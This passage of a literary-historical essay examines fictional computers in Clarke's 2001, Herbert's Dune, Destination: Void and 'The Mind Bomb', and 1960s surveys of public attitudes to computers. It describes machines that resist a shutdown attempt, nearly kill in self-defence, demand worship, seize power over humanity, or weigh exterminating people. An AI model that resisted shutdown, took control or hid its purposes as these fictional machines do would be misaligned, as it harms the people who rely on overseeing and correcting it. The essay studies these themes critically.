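But the planners knew about the order from the beginning and did not see the danger either. Clarke doesn't show that a HAL with nothing to hide would have stayed safe. A reader who believes him also has to accept that a computer can suffer from something like guilt. Kubrick's explanation would require a different remedy, since a machine that cannot bear to be wrong might break down even on a mission with no secrets.

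### What Minsky and Good contributed

Kubrick consulted both Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good. About thirty years later, in an interview for David Stork's book *HAL's Legacy* (1997), Minsky recalled seeing a colourful set that Kubrick's designers had built for the computer. By his account, he told Kubrick that it was beautiful but that a real machine would just be a lot of little black boxes, and Kubrick replaced it with something plainer. The story concerns HAL's appearance, not its motives. Biographical accounts of Good usually mention that he advised Kubrick on supercomputers, but not what he told him.

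Clarke put Minsky and Good into the novel, where in an imagined 1980s they show how neural networks can grow automatically under a learning program, much as a human brain develops. Nobody would ever know the precise details of such a brain, and they would in any case be "millions of times too complex for human understanding". The passage resembles Good's 1962 note on the "judgements" of machines, but Clarke could have found something like the idea in Good's published work, so the resemblance does not prove that either man proposed it to him.

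Clarke evidently saw no difficulty in giving HAL a brain that nobody could understand and then, a few chapters later, explaining in ordinary English why it went wrong. He had invented HAL and knew what was troubling it, but the engineers in his story would have had to work it out from the outside.

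## Frank Herbert's Dune and Destination: Void, 1963 to 1966

Frank Herbert's *Dune* takes place more than ten thousand years after the Butlerian Jihad, a revolt that ended in a religious ban on thinking machines. Herbert explains the ban in a few sentences. Touponce (1988), in *Frank Herbert*, dates the first instalment to December 1963, in *Analog*, the magazine formerly called *Astounding*. The serial finished in May 1965, and the book came out the same year.

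The Jihad comes up early, when a Reverend Mother of the Bene Gesserit talks to Paul Atreides, a duke's fifteen-year-old son, after putting him through a painful test. The Bene Gesserit are an order of women who train their minds and work behind the scenes in politics. The Reverend Mother tells Paul that people once turned their thinking over to machines, hoping this would set them free, but that it only allowed "other men with machines to enslave them". Paul replies with the commandment that came out of the revolt: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a man's mind." She thinks the commandment should have forbidden machines that "counterfeit" a human mind. She says the revolt took away a crutch and forced human minds to develop.

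In the glossary at the back of the book, Herbert describes the Jihad as a 93-year crusade against computers, thinking machines and conscious robots. In an appendix on religion, he writes that people overthrew "the god of machine-logic" and adopted a new principle, "Man may not be replaced."

None of these passages describes a machine that disobeys its owners or has a purpose they cannot read. The Reverend Mother's masters are men who plainly wanted to rule, and everyone else made it easy for them by giving up the habit of judging for themselves. Herbert still held this view in *God Emperor of Dune* (1981), in which the emperor Leto says that the Jihad's target was "a machine-attitude as much as the machines". The glossary's phrase "conscious robots" leaves room for a more ordinary robot war, but Herbert never described one.

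Herbert had a similar complaint about Asimov. O'Reilly's *Frank Herbert* (1981) quotes Herbert's essay on the *Foundation* stories, where scientists forecast the behaviour of whole populations and steer history for centuries. Herbert objects to the assumption that these "scientist-shamans know best" and that science can give people a future without surprises. The *Foundation* scientists are human, but Asimov's Susan Calvin was just as willing to let the Machines choose humanity's future.

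The ban in *Dune* gives people little freedom. An emperor and a few noble families own the planets, and they use Mentats, people trained in rapid calculation, in place of computers. Somebody tries to kill Paul with a hunter-seeker, a floating metal needle that a hidden human operator has to steer from nearby. Unlike Sheckley's watchbirds, it doesn't interpret its orders, and anyone who finds it knows that a person sent it.

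In *Dune*, the unreadable purposes are those of people rather than machines. For generations the Bene Gesserit have arranged marriages and births to produce a man with mental powers they lack, and most of the people they breed don't know it. They expect to control him. As O'Reilly points out, they wanted to use as their instrument a man who could see further than they could, so he was bound to see what was wrong with their plan. Paul turns out to be that man, and he refuses to be controlled. I. J. Good had the same difficulty with his ultraintelligent machine, which was supposed to be cleverer than everybody and still docile.

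### Which Butler?

Herbert does not explain in *Dune* who Butler was. Readers usually infer, with good reason, a connection to Samuel Butler, the Victorian writer whom Turing and Wiener both cited.

On 13 June 1863, when Samuel Butler was a sheep farmer in New Zealand, a Christchurch newspaper printed his letter "Darwin among the Machines". He argued that machines were evolving as animals do, only much faster, and that people already spent their lives feeding and repairing them. In time, he thought, man would be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. He called for "war to the death" and the destruction of every machine, and argued that if people could not bring themselves to do this, they were already slaves.

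In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller reaches a country where officials are horrified by his watch. A professor had persuaded their ancestors that machines would take over, and the ancestors destroyed every invention of the previous 271 years. They first argued for several years about whether to spare a kind of mangle that washerwomen used, and decided it was dangerous. A civil war followed.

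Butler and Herbert therefore both describe an ancient revolt and a ban that outlasts it, and Herbert's revolt carries Butler's name, which seems too much for coincidence. But if Herbert took the revolt from Butler, he changed the reason for it. Butler's machines evolve into masters whether or not anybody intends it, while in the Reverend Mother's account the machines stay obedient and their owners become the masters. A ban on clever machines would completely remove the danger Butler describes, but it would take away only one of the means Herbert's slave-owners could use to control people.

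Later writers named the revolt after characters of their own instead of Samuel Butler. In *The Dune Encyclopedia* (1984), which Herbert's friend Willis McNelly compiled, the namesake is Jehanne Butler, who loses her unborn child because of a decision by a computer that runs a hospital. She resembles a citizen in one of Lem's examples more than she resembles anyone in *Dune*.

### The prequels' robot rulers

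In 2002 Herbert's son Brian and the novelist Kevin J. Anderson published *Dune: The Butlerian Jihad*, the first of three novels about the revolt. In their account, a group of ambitious humans called the Titans use machines to seize a lazy and comfortable empire. One Titan then hands too much of his work to an artificial intelligence, Omnius, which takes power for itself. By the time the first novel opens, Omnius has ruled many planets for centuries through copies of itself, and keeps human slaves. A robot named Erasmus, who studies people by experimenting on them, kills Serena Butler's small son, and the revolt that follows is named after her.

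The Reverend Mother's story survives in the trilogy only through the Titans, men with machines who enslave other men and whose downfall comes from letting a machine do their thinking. But they now serve Omnius, and most of the trilogy is about a war between humanity and robots, so the commandment becomes a precaution against a defeated enemy.

Someone who knows only the prequels would watch for a machine that seizes power, but the Reverend Mother's warning applies to a computer that does exactly what its owner wants, if everyone else has come to depend on it. People who invoke the Jihad against artificial intelligence today may have either danger in mind.

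### A voyage meant to go wrong

Herbert wrote much more about how someone might build a thinking machine. *Galaxy* published "Do I Wake or Dream?" whole in a single issue, and Author Wars' *Galaxy Magazine, August 1965* lists it as a complete novel. It became the book *Destination: Void* in 1966, and Herbert revised it in 1978.

The starship *Earthling* carries about three thousand people in hibernation and a small waking crew, all of them clones from a sterile nursery on the Moon. A human brain, which surgeons took from a dying infant and connected to the ship, is supposed to run it for most of the journey to the star Tau Ceti. Six earlier ships have vanished. In the opening chapter, which Baen reproduces, the first two brains have stopped responding. The third has gone mad and killed three of the crew, one of them with runaway cargo. The engineer, John Bickel, has just cut its feeding tube.

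The project's planners intended all this. Its director explains in a lecture, quoted as a chapter epigraph, that "the motivator is frustration". The planners built in false goals and failures, and they chose Tau Ceti because it has no habitable planet. Their real aim is to make the crew build an artificial consciousness. Researchers on the Moon had kept drifting away from the problem, as if something in them resisted it, so the planners arranged for the crew to die unless they solved it. An earlier attempt on Earth had destroyed people and equipment, which made a distant ship seem a safer laboratory.

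The crew could slow down and let their descendants finish the journey. Bickel can't consider this, because the planners have implanted in him a compulsion to press on. Only Raja Flattery, the chaplain and psychiatrist, knows the real purpose of the voyage. In *2001*, three years later, officials again hide a mission's purpose from the men on board, but the computer knows it.

Bickel works out a good deal anyway. He reasons that the planners are hard-headed people and somebody must have foreseen that the brains might fail, so it is odd that nobody prepared the crew for it. He can picture the meetings, down to the coffee cups and full ashtrays. Unlike Wheat in "The Mind Bomb", he is trying to understand the purpose of people much like himself.

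### Building the Ox

Bickel's first problem is what Herbert calls infinite design. A computer that follows instructions needs one for every situation it may meet, and nobody can foresee every danger to a starship. An engineer who tried to list a response to every combination of faults in forty devices, each of which either works or doesn't, would need 2⁴⁰ entries, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that wrote a million entries a second would finish in thirteen days. For sixty devices it would need more than 36,000 years, and the list would still cover only faults in those devices.

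Bickel concludes that the ship needs a conscious controller, which can make a judgement from too little information. *Herbert's Wake* (2020), a blog essay on the magazine version, calls this silly, since a thermostat controls a house without a mouse brain inside it. The objection is fair against part of the argument, because a thermostat's single rule covers every temperature, including those in weather that nobody listed. But if the house catches fire, the thermostat can only turn off the heating. Ashby's homeostat, which tried new settings at random until its needles settled, could handle a wider range of disturbances, and nobody needed to suppose that it was conscious.

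Herbert also uses chance. Bickel builds a test device, the Ox, and gives it a random inhibitory pattern that cancels some instructions and lets others through. O'Reilly notes that this would only produce garbage on an ordinary computer.

The *Earthling*'s message translator gets around this. The Moon base sends every message on five hundred channels at once, and the translator compares the copies with one another and with the English in its memory to put together the most likely version. Suppose a message is in dots and dashes, and static changes one in five of them into the other. Choosing the most common symbol among three copies would still give a wrong answer about one time in ten. With five hundred copies, it would almost never do so, as long as the static affected each copy independently.

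Bickel combines the two, so the computer loses much of what it receives but still makes a whole out of the rest. Prudence Weygand, the medical officer, says that human senses also deliver information in pieces. Bickel thinks consciousness joins the pieces and discards whatever doesn't matter. He describes something real about perception, but the translator already did this before he worked on it, and nobody on board had thought it was conscious.

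Bickel meant to keep these experiments away from the ship's main computer. The Ox was supposed to draw on that computer through a one-way gate, with nothing going back. But the planners had added connections that do not appear on the crew's diagrams, so everything Bickel tries on the Ox also goes into the main computer. This rearranges the addresses of all the data, and the crew can then reach the computer they once understood only through the Ox, which nobody has finished designing.

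In further experiments, Bickel makes the computer more sensitive to some signals than to others and gives it rhythms like those of a brain. To see whether it can learn guilt, he has it search for information about death and lets it kill an animal embryo in the ship's tanks to fill gaps in that information.

### Black box and white box

Bickel keeps wondering what he has left out. He cannot list everything a mind does, so he decides to copy one without understanding it. His own brain is the black box, the system he can't take apart, and the computer is a white box he has built to resemble his brain as closely as he can. He expects that if he links the two and feeds them the same bursts of random electrical noise, his brain will transfer its pattern of action to the machine.

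*Herbert's Wake* traces Herbert's use of such techniques to Norbert Wiener. The vocabulary is consistent with this, since Wiener used both terms, "black box" and "white box", in the second edition of *Cybernetics* (1961). His black box is much like Ashby's, and a white box is built to a known plan to produce a chosen relation between input and output. Wiener described how to make a white box behave like a black one by feeding the same noise to both.

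As a simple example with invented numbers, suppose the black box takes in two signals, *a* and *b*, and puts out 3*a* − 2*b*, but the engineer doesn't know this. He sends in four pairs of pulses and multiplies each output by each input.

| *a* | *b* | Output | Output × *a* | Output × *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 5 | 5 | −5 |
| −1 | 1 | −5 | 5 | −5 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
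| | | **Average** | **3** | **−2** |

The averages are the two numbers he was looking for. He sets the dials of his white box to 3 and −2, and it now gives the same outputs as the black box. With random noise he would need a longer run. Wiener's mathematics also covered much more complicated boxes, whose outputs depend on past signals as well as present ones.

Wiener's engineer still doesn't know what is inside the black box, but he can read the dial settings on his copy of it. Bickel's white box became unreadable when the Ox rearranged it. If the transfer works, he will have a second black box that controls the ship.

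The science is also much weaker at this point. Wiener's method relies on the black box behaving consistently while the averages build up, but a brain changes as it learns. Even a perfect result would copy only how Bickel responds to signals, but Herbert has the machine take over his hopes and fears as well.

### The destruct button

The transfer nearly overwhelms Bickel, who feels the ship as his own body and hears colours. The computer then produces one sentence, "The universe has no center," and shuts itself off. Bickel decides that he has asked it to be conscious of everything at once, with no relief, the same demand that had destroyed the three brains. Gerrill Timberlake, the life-systems engineer, thinks it lacks a point of view because it has no way to tell where it ends and the universe begins.

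The crew argue about whether to switch it on again. Flattery, whom the planners have conditioned to destroy the ship if the experiment becomes too dangerous, decides that it has and presses a hidden button. Everyone on board now has ten minutes to live, and a capsule leaves for Earth with the research results.

The computer should have carried out the command, but it wakes up instead. Herbert explains that it now knows it can die. A mind with no end would have to take account of everything, which is the infinite design problem again. Mortality gives the computer a reason to attend to some things before others, and an edge of the kind Timberlake said it lacked. The idea is more philosophical than technical, and O'Reilly finds sources for it in Heidegger and Buddhism.

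In *Destination: Void*, Flattery waits until the machine has shown what it might become before he tries to stop it. The delay seems prudent, but his attempt provides the final element the machine needed. This is a problem for anyone who hopes, like Turing, to rely on an off switch. *Herbert's Wake* adds that discovering Flattery can kill it almost makes the computer kill in self-defence.

In a moment, the machine in *Destination: Void* takes the ship to Tau Ceti and makes one of the dead planets there fit to live on. It doesn't kill anyone. It tells the crew to wait while it wakes the colonists, because they must all be together for a decision: "You must decide how you will worship Me."

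### Where the demand comes from

The crew have watched every stage of the machine's construction, and nobody deliberately put in a rule about worship, but O'Reilly thinks they put one in without knowing. According to O'Reilly, Bickel became the computer's unconscious when he copied his mind into it, and his wish for a protector was copied too. The computer had also picked up Flattery's prayers through equipment he was using to monitor the others. Bickel tells Flattery, "Whatever religion is to you, that's what it'd be to the Ox."

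O'Reilly reads the computer as the modern equivalent of Paul Atreides, a saviour whom frightened people create and then cannot control. The crew's troubles began when they lost the brain that had shielded them from the unknown, and they built another to replace it. O'Reilly connects this with the pursuit of absolutes, a wider theme in Herbert's work, and groups a computer that could foresee everything with perfect peace and perfect foreknowledge.

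O'Reilly draws on Herbert's statements about his work, and his account fits both *Destination: Void* and *Dune*. It also explains the machine's purpose, which otherwise has no apparent source. The machine protects the crew extremely well and gives them a planet that their makers never meant them to have. It is a false protector only in the sense that O'Reilly distrusts the crew's need for it. By the end, the danger has sharpened their own minds so much that they could have flown the ship by hand.

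If he is right, the crew could not read the computer's purpose in advance because it was partly their own. Williamson's Sledge could at least reread the Prime Directive he had written. To predict the computer's purpose, Bickel would have had to know what he secretly wanted before he made the transfer, and he could not have learned that from a better diagram of the machine.

*Herbert's Wake* suggests that this demand for worship gave Herbert a backstory for *Dune*, whose people do not trust artificial minds, but this is unlikely because *Dune* was already running in *Analog* in 1963. Still, "the god of machine-logic", which the rebels overthrow in the *Dune* appendix, would also fairly describe the machine that becomes conscious on the *Earthling*.

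### Generations of misunderstanding

Herbert and the poet Bill Ransom returned to the computer's demand in *The Jesus Incident* (1979). According to O'Reilly, generations of people have turned it into dogma. They call the computer Ship, and either beg it for favours or rebel against it. Ship has replayed human history repeatedly, hoping they will understand what it meant, and has grown tired of this. It puts a group of them on a poisonous planet, Pandora, for a last attempt, and will destroy humanity if they fail.

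A poet finally understands what Ship wants by talking to it without pleading or resisting. "That's all Ship ever asked of us," he says, meaning that people were supposed to find their own humanity and live up to it.

So Ship's purpose was benevolent and can be stated in a sentence. O'Reilly blames the humans for failing to grasp it, but they heard a machine with godlike powers order them to worship it, and they did roughly what most people would take those words to mean. Ship is nearly omniscient and could have told them they were wrong. Like the planners with Bickel, it prefers that they find out for themselves and is prepared to let them die if they don't.

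The explanation came fourteen years after the sentence, in a book Herbert co-wrote, so it is poor evidence of what he had in mind in 1965. Readers of *Galaxy* had only the last line, and they could not tell from it whether the computer wanted obedience, love, or something else for which it had chosen the nearest human word.

### Is the engineering only scenery?

Many readers have found the technical talk hard to read, and some think it is there for show. *Herbert's Wake* suggests that Herbert read some articles in a library and crammed the jargon into a story. It quotes a reference to "21.006 centimeters of the K-A4 neurofiber" and mocks Weygand's discovery that an enzyme must be the secret of consciousness because the prostate gland contains plenty of it. It also reports that in 1967 the critic Judith Merril called much of the book "unreadable". In a reader's review titled *Destination: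 Void*, Bormgans (2019) allows the passages some technical merit but says that they still read like gobbledygook, and that nobody has ever used the novel as a manual for building a conscious machine.

Touponce is kinder, saying that people admire the book as a model of "cybernetic" science fiction. He notes that the revised edition has an appendix explaining some of the mathematics. O'Reilly admires the ideas but finds little plot, and thinks the minor characters often speak only to disguise that Herbert was writing a treatise.

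The critics are right that nobody could build the Ox, and Herbert could have given the neurofiber any other length without affecting the story. But the story depends on the hidden connections and the transfer. Without the connections, the crew would still have had a computer they could use without the Ox, and without the transfer, the novel would not explain why the machine wants to be worshipped.

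## Frank Herbert's "The Mind Bomb", 1969

The crew of the *Earthling* built their own machine and could argue about what they had put into it. In "The Mind Bomb", published four years later, nobody has been inside the machine's defences for thousands of centuries. The people of Palos, a seaside town, believe it is some kind of artificial intelligence, mainly because "Everybody says it", as Wheat's wife puts it.

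In the October 1969 issue of IF, a line beside the title gives a more flattering description of the machine, calling it "infinitely wise and endlessly good". The line also says that the machine created a world so sane that it could only go mad. The story contains much more evidence of the madness than of the wisdom.

### Two views of one tower

Herbert alternates between Wheat's room and the private records of the Being Machine. The Machine notes that the season is hot and desolate and that people "must be entertained in such a season", and it starts to build. Wheat, watching from across the plaza, never learns why.

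The Machine labels the tower "Palace of Palos Culture" and orders it to produce a small increase in discontent. Under one of the Machine's laws, discontent makes people ready for adventure, and their lives should look dangerous without being so. The Machine listens to clerks typing all over town and records that one is writing a love letter on office time. An official elsewhere has kept a basket of apples for himself. The Machine counts both as good signs, because its founding rule, the Prime Law, calls for an end to bureaucracy. The Prime Law also includes a prediction that people will one day stop running from "the enemies within" and see themselves as giants who can hold the stars in their hands.

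From the plaza, people see an orange tower with black ribs and no windows climb past a hundred storeys. Its sign changes to "Institute of Palos Communication", and a smaller line offers twenty thousand cubicles with no waiting. A flame at the top writes a message across fifty kilometres of sky, saying that the books of Daniel and Genesis are as good as Freud on dreams. The Machine is analysing the dreams of everyone asleep, so the remark makes sense as a note on its work. A psychotic in a distant village, who does not know about the analysis, later founds a religion on the words.

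Even the reader gets a peculiar explanation for the new sign. The Machine thinks the problem through in Kersan-Pueblo, a language that marks what it reports as hearsay. It concludes that people cannot acquire culture from outside or by hearsay, so a palace that hands out culture is pointless. This careful reasoning leads the Machine to keep the building and change its name.

The two narratives also influence each other. When the Machine composes a new Law of Culture, Wheat announces that there is a new law, though he can't say how he knows. Later he tells his wife that he will ask for twenty million to start an Institute of Palos Communication, and the Machine then gives the tower that name. She thinks it has been listening and is playing a joke on him. But the Machine has just been sending out half-formed "thought ignitions", so Wheat may have got the name from the Machine.

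This makes it hard to trust anything Wheat says about the Machine's purpose. He calls the tower a "mind bomb" that will break down the barriers between rich and poor, and he speaks as though someone were feeding him the words. "What rich?" his wife asks. "What poor?" If the Machine can put a theory about itself into Wheat's head, his hunches are not independent evidence.

### What it has taken

The Machine has taken people's gold, most of the books, the choice of a husband or wife, people's privacy, and all their industry except things like the loom that Wheat's wife works at. It has also banned combustion engines and stopped families from moving about freely, though it lets hordes of tourists wander where they like. Some people say it limits conception. Much of the rest is hearsay too. The gold went in one day, "so it was said", and nobody in the story has seen any of the killings that Wheat's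 wife mentions.

An observation helps choose between two theories only if one of them makes it more likely than the other does. The couple come up with at least five theories, and the missing gold is easy to fit to each. The Machine's records, which they can't see, contain some support for nearly all of these theories.

| Theory | Why the gold might have gone | What the Machine's records contain |
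|---|---|---|
| Punishment (his wife) | People did something wrong | A question about what judgment could be worse than people's own judgment of themselves |
| Correction (Wheat) | Gold made people greedy | The prediction that people will see themselves as they really are |
| Entertainment (Wheat) | Its disappearance was a spectacle, like the tower | The note that people need entertaining in hot weather |
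| A joke (his wife) | The Machine enjoys teasing them | No joke about Wheat, but a plan to make people slightly discontented |
| No purpose (Wheat) | No reason | A suspicion that its own ideas are false |

Wheat and his wife argue as though only one theory could be right. Her best argument is that you don't kill people to correct them. This is true of the people who die, but a machine might kill some people to correct the rest. When Wheat objects that they haven't done anything to deserve punishment, she says, "You don't know that." A forgotten crime could explain any loss, and Wheat can't rule one out because most of the books are gone.

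She also suggests that the Machine might be like a marble rattling in a box, which could be almost anywhere each time someone opened the box. If so, any pattern in the losses would be an accident, and further losses would not help them much.

The records inside the Machine might settle the matter, but people can't get at them while the Machine can keep them out. Wheat says that to stop it, they would first have to find out what it is. His only other idea is to talk to it, and when he wonders if anyone has ever tried, his wife asks where its ears are.

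### About fifteen answers

The Machine sees Wheat running towards the tower and makes a door for him. He finds himself in a glowing cube about three metres across, and the door disappears. He asks what the Machine is, why somebody built it and what its purpose is. He reads in blue writing on the wall that his world no longer has any clearly definable ethnic groups.

Wheat asks what ethnic groups are, and whether the Machine is an entertainment device. The Machine lists Confucius, Einstein, Genghis Khan, Richard Nixon and eight others, and says they all shared common ancestry. When he complains that an institute of communication ought to communicate, it calls their conversation "an exchange of mental events". When he asks for the door, it asks whether he truly believes the sun is a ball of red-hot copper.

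Wheat is confused partly because he doesn't know the names. The reply about common ancestry is relevant to his question, but the Machine has taken away the books that might have told him who these people were. He has the same problem with the writing in the sky, and asks who the devil Galileo is. The writing tells Palos that Galileo gets credit that rightly belongs to Aristarchus of Samos, a Greek astronomer who put the sun at the centre of the universe some eighteen centuries earlier.

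Wheat also can't tell which of the Machine's statements are answers to his questions. When he asks if it is alive and conscious, it says that people confuse nerve impulses with consciousness and don't suspect their own potential. This sounds relevant, so he asks if it is supposed to bring people up to their potential. It asks what religious admonitions he heeds. Wheat wonders whether the connection was an illusion, which is sensible, because anyone who makes enough remarks about religion, death and the mind will sometimes happen to address what another person has just asked.

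At last he screams his first question again and gets a direct answer. The Prime Law conceives the Machine as a "thought-envelope". The Machine qualifies this definition, the only one he gets, by adding that words can't express the real facts of existence because they stay fixed while everything else changes.

The Machine's earlier replies make more sense once the reader has finished the story. The Machine eventually concludes that its makers wanted to make people all alike. If so, its statement that ethnic groups no longer exist was a fair reply to a man who had asked about its purpose, because it was reporting that part of the job was done. When Wheat asks again why somebody built it, the Machine tells him that insanity is the loss of true self-memory, and may be describing itself.

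This reading requires Wheat to have known the ending, and it doesn't explain the copper sun or why the Machine tells him that Freud was agoraphobic. Herbert may simply have wanted nonsense that occasionally makes sense. Wheat gets about fifteen messages but is no better off than Byerley, who got only one sentence from Asimov's Machine.

### Machine-plus-Wheat

Wheat kicks the wall and screams. The Machine reduces him to atomic elements, examines them, and puts him back together as a flow of moments joined to its own impulses. Herbert calls the result "Machine-plus-Wheat".

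The combined mind notices that its thinking seems very clear only because it leaves so much out. It compares this to a shadow play about somebody's life, which loses the emotions and turns gestures into caricature, while the spectator enjoys the clarity and forgets what is missing. The Machine then feels loneliness, its first emotion.

The Machine returns Wheat's body altered. A medic finds that he has two hearts, a perfectly round stomach and intestines in an even spiral. His wife notices that the veins in his eyes run in straight lines from the pupils. "I've been edited," he says. His body is the best evidence anyone in Palos gets of the Machine's tastes, and it evidently likes geometric regularity. This is consistent with a world in which every adult is about two metres tall and has the same olive skin.

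Wheat now understands a good deal about the Machine but has trouble explaining it. In the plaza, he tries to prepare an answer in case the tourists ask what the Machine is, but can't find the words. He manages to tell his wife that its makers wanted to perfect people's lives but built in a flaw. They gave it language and logic, he says, but it had no thoughts until the two of them shared. She decides he has a fever.

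### Doubting the Prime Law

The crew in *Destination: Void* set out to make a conscious machine, but this one becomes conscious by taking an old man apart. It can now suppose for the first time that the Prime Law is mistaken, and it considers three possibilities:

- It could kill all sentient life on the planet and start again with basic cells, controlling their development in accordance with the Prime Law.
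- It could erase its recent experience and so get rid of the new ability, which disturbs it.
- It could question the Prime Law.

The Machine's first option is to exterminate people and raise a better-behaved species. It could do this without breaking the law, which promises people the stars but apparently doesn't forbid killing them all. If it chose the second option, people would go on living as before, and the Machine would forget that it had ever had a choice.

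Nobody outside could have told which the Machine would choose. While it is still exploring its new ability, it writes "You have taken away our Jesus Christ" across the sky, making to people a complaint that they might have made to it. Wheat takes the message to mean that they are about to lose something else. He also tells his wife, rightly, that he doesn't know what the Machine will do now and that it may destroy them all.

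Williamson's Sledge locked the Prime Directive so that no human could change it, and his humanoids never thought of changing it themselves. Herbert's Machine can doubt its own founding rule. Although that looks like an improvement, for about a day everyone in Herbert's world depends on how the Machine happens to use an ability they don't know it has.

### What the makers wanted

The Machine decides that its makers were trying to avoid acting and taking responsibility themselves by leaving both to it. They thought they wanted homogeneity, and they knew that achieving it would kill millions or even billions of people. They had wanted the dead to be faceless, so the Machine refuses to count them.

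Wheat told his wife that the makers wanted to perfect people's lives. His account and the Machine's can both be true, because his explains what they built the Machine to do and the Machine's explains why they wanted a machine to do it. People who wanted a better world but not the blame for any harm it required would have had both reasons. The Machine's charge is harder to check, though, because its makers aren't there to reply and the Machine, conscious for about a day, seems to be inferring their motives from its own design.

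Herbert had already attacked the wish to make people alike. O'Reilly's *An Ecology of Consciousness*, a chapter on the novel *The Eyes of Heisenberg* (1966), quotes Herbert's complaint about a "planning-octopus" that reaches ever deeper into individual life. In the novel, immortal rulers have geneticists keep human variety within bounds, and are bored for thousands of years in a world where nothing changes. Herbert thought the force behind life might aim "to produce as many different models as possible", but the Being Machine has reduced their number throughout its rule.

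The editor's page in the same issue of IF resembles the Machine's verdict. In it, Ejler Jakobsson writes that his typesetters, who depend on a computer he calls Baby Machine, are afraid to approach the door their predecessors left by, because "too much responsibility" lies beyond it. As editor, Jakobsson had presumably read "The Mind Bomb", which starts two pages later, but he doesn't mention it, and the resemblance may be an accident.

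Jakobsson also thinks Baby Machine mangles words because it has a brain and a program but no memory, and he looks forward to an Adult Machine that remembers things and speaks to people who understand it. Herbert's machine remembers Confucius and Aristarchus and writes in complete sentences, but the people of Palos find it no easier to understand. They also have no alternative to it, whereas Jakobsson could take his magazine to another printer.

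### The fall of the tower

The Machine's records stop when it knows "the violent thing it must do". It would like to sigh, but its makers gave it no way to. From then on, the reader has to interpret events from outside, like everyone else in Palos.

The tower falls slowly towards the sea, and its tip breaks off below the cliff. People ask why it fell and whether the Machine has taken anything this time. Wheat searches his mind for the Machine's presence, finds nothing, and says it is dead. It has presumably destroyed itself. His wife had wondered the day before if it might incorporate "its own end", but this was one of many guesses, and neither of them had reason to prefer it.

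Wheat leads a mob down into the tunnels, and people do the same all over the world. They tear out the last golden wire, which may be where some of the gold went, and crush the last piece of glass. People are finally free to find out what the Machine was for, but they spend the night destroying the only place where the answer might be, and Herbert doesn't mention anyone stopping to look for records.

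Wheat comes up with a jagged cut across the knuckles of his left hand. "We think we're free of it," he says, and then, "I cut myself. I did it to myself." He carries the hand home as though the cut were the most important thing that had ever happened. The makers wanted a machine to act for them and take the blame. Wheat alone is responsible for his cut, so he has regained a little of the responsibility they gave up.

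His words also have a gloomier sense. People built the Machine, so whatever it did to them, they did to themselves. "We think" suggests he doubts whether they have lost the wish that produced it, and he still appears to have the second heart.

His wife says, "You're drunk," as she did when he told her about the new law. He has become about as hard for her to understand as the Machine was.

### Could the Machine read itself?

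Even the Machine may be unable to read its own purpose. Before Wheat enters the tower, the Machine finds that the symbols through which it sifts reality no longer fit the universe. It records that there must be "a false idea system" somewhere and searches its languages for a way round the problem, but finds none. Wheat says afterwards that the Machine had been trying to refute itself but had no imagination to do it with.

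But the Machine knows the Prime Law all along. It compares its actions with the law, and it can say why it wants the people of Palos to be discontented. In this sense it understands its own purpose far better than Wheat does. But it can't ask whether the law is a good one, or why anybody wanted it, until it has shared his mind.

The Machine's experience suggests that Wheat expects too much from the records. The Machine had them the whole time and did not learn from them what was wrong. If Wheat had broken in and found the Prime Law, he would have read a prediction about giants and stars. He would still have had to work out how arranged marriages and a ban on engines would bring this about.

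### A new title and very little criticism

A British edition of the magazine published the story in November 1969, and *The Best from If, Volume I* reprinted it, according to Author Wars' catalogue entry *The Mind Bomb*. By 1975 the story had a new title, "The Being Machine", which was used in *The Best of Frank Herbert* that year and in a paperback selection in 1976, both listed in Author Wars' *The Being Machine*. The 2014 Tor collection also uses the later title, according to the contents list in Worlds Without End's *The Collected Stories of Frank Herbert*.

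Translations have kept the word "bomb" in the title. Author Wars' *La bomba mentale* records an Italian version from 1980, and BDFI, a French science fiction database, lists a collection that includes "La Bombe mentale". None of these catalogues explains the change of title. The original title is a phrase that the Machine may have made Wheat say, while the new one is the narrator's name for the Machine.

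Critics have paid the story very little attention. The bibliography in O'Reilly's book on Herbert lists the two titles separately, without connecting them, and the index includes neither. *Something Beyond the Chaos*, Robert Minto's long review of the *Collected Stories* in Open Letters Monthly, doesn't name it. Minto observes that Herbert liked to write about systems whose inertia contains "the seeds of its own destruction", which describes the Being Machine well. He also says that every story after "The Tactful Saboteur" (1964) was a delight, but that praise covers twenty stories in the book, including "The Being Machine".

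## Public opinion and the first critics of incomprehensible programs, 1963 to 1977

Wheat's wife believed that the machine under Palos was an artificial intelligence because everybody said so, and most Americans of the 1960s knew about computers in much the same way. Few had seen one in person, but they read about computers in the newspapers and watched them on television on election nights. Robert S. Lee, a sociologist who studied public attitudes as a consultant at IBM, argued in the December 1966 issue of the computer trade magazine Datamation that the machines had still affected these people, giving them a dim sense that the world had changed and that man no longer held the same position in it.

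Lee's evidence came from a May 1963 survey in which interviewers spoke to a cross-section of 3,000 Americans. His team had first explored what people said about computers, so that the questions would cover the full range of opinion. The survey included the statement that these machines might someday be running our lives.

### Two attitudes at once

In a 1970 article for *Public Opinion Quarterly*, Lee identified two attitudes toward the computer. The dominant view was that it is a beneficial tool that helps businesses, speeds up science and guides spacecraft. People who held the other view saw it as an awesome thinking machine and felt uneasy and rather inferior.

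The two attitudes were independent, so Lee could not predict from a man's admiration for computers whether they also unnerved him. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 percent of people see the computer as a useful tool and 40 percent see it as an awesome thinking machine. If the attitudes are independent, 28 percent (0.7 × 0.4) hold both, and the admirers are as likely to be uneasy as everybody else. *A survey of attitudes toward computers*, a later Australian study, summarises Lee's result as showing that people saw computers as either tools or thinking machines. This leaves out his most interesting finding, that one person could be excited and uneasy about the same machine.

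Lee also reported that the unease did not centre on jobs, although people had good reason to worry about them. An advertisement in the same issue of Datamation offered a reading machine that could replace "all—or almost all" of a company's keypunch operators. Elsewhere in the issue, Martin Gainsbrugh argued that automation had not raised unemployment, which averaged around 5 percent from 1940 to 1965 and 4.7 percent from 1900 to 1929. He thought job losses made headlines because they were concentrated in one firm or industry at a time, while new jobs were scattered across the economy.

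According to Lee, people were anxious chiefly about the idea of "some sort of science-fiction machine" that could do the thinking they had supposed only humans could do. The phrase is Lee's, so it doesn't show that his interviewees had read any science fiction. They also seem to have feared being outdone more than being deceived. A person may feel humbled by a machine that does algebra in a second, even if he knows what the algebra is for. The statement about machines running our lives is closer to Asimov and Williamson, but someone could agree with it without thinking that the machines would hide their aims.

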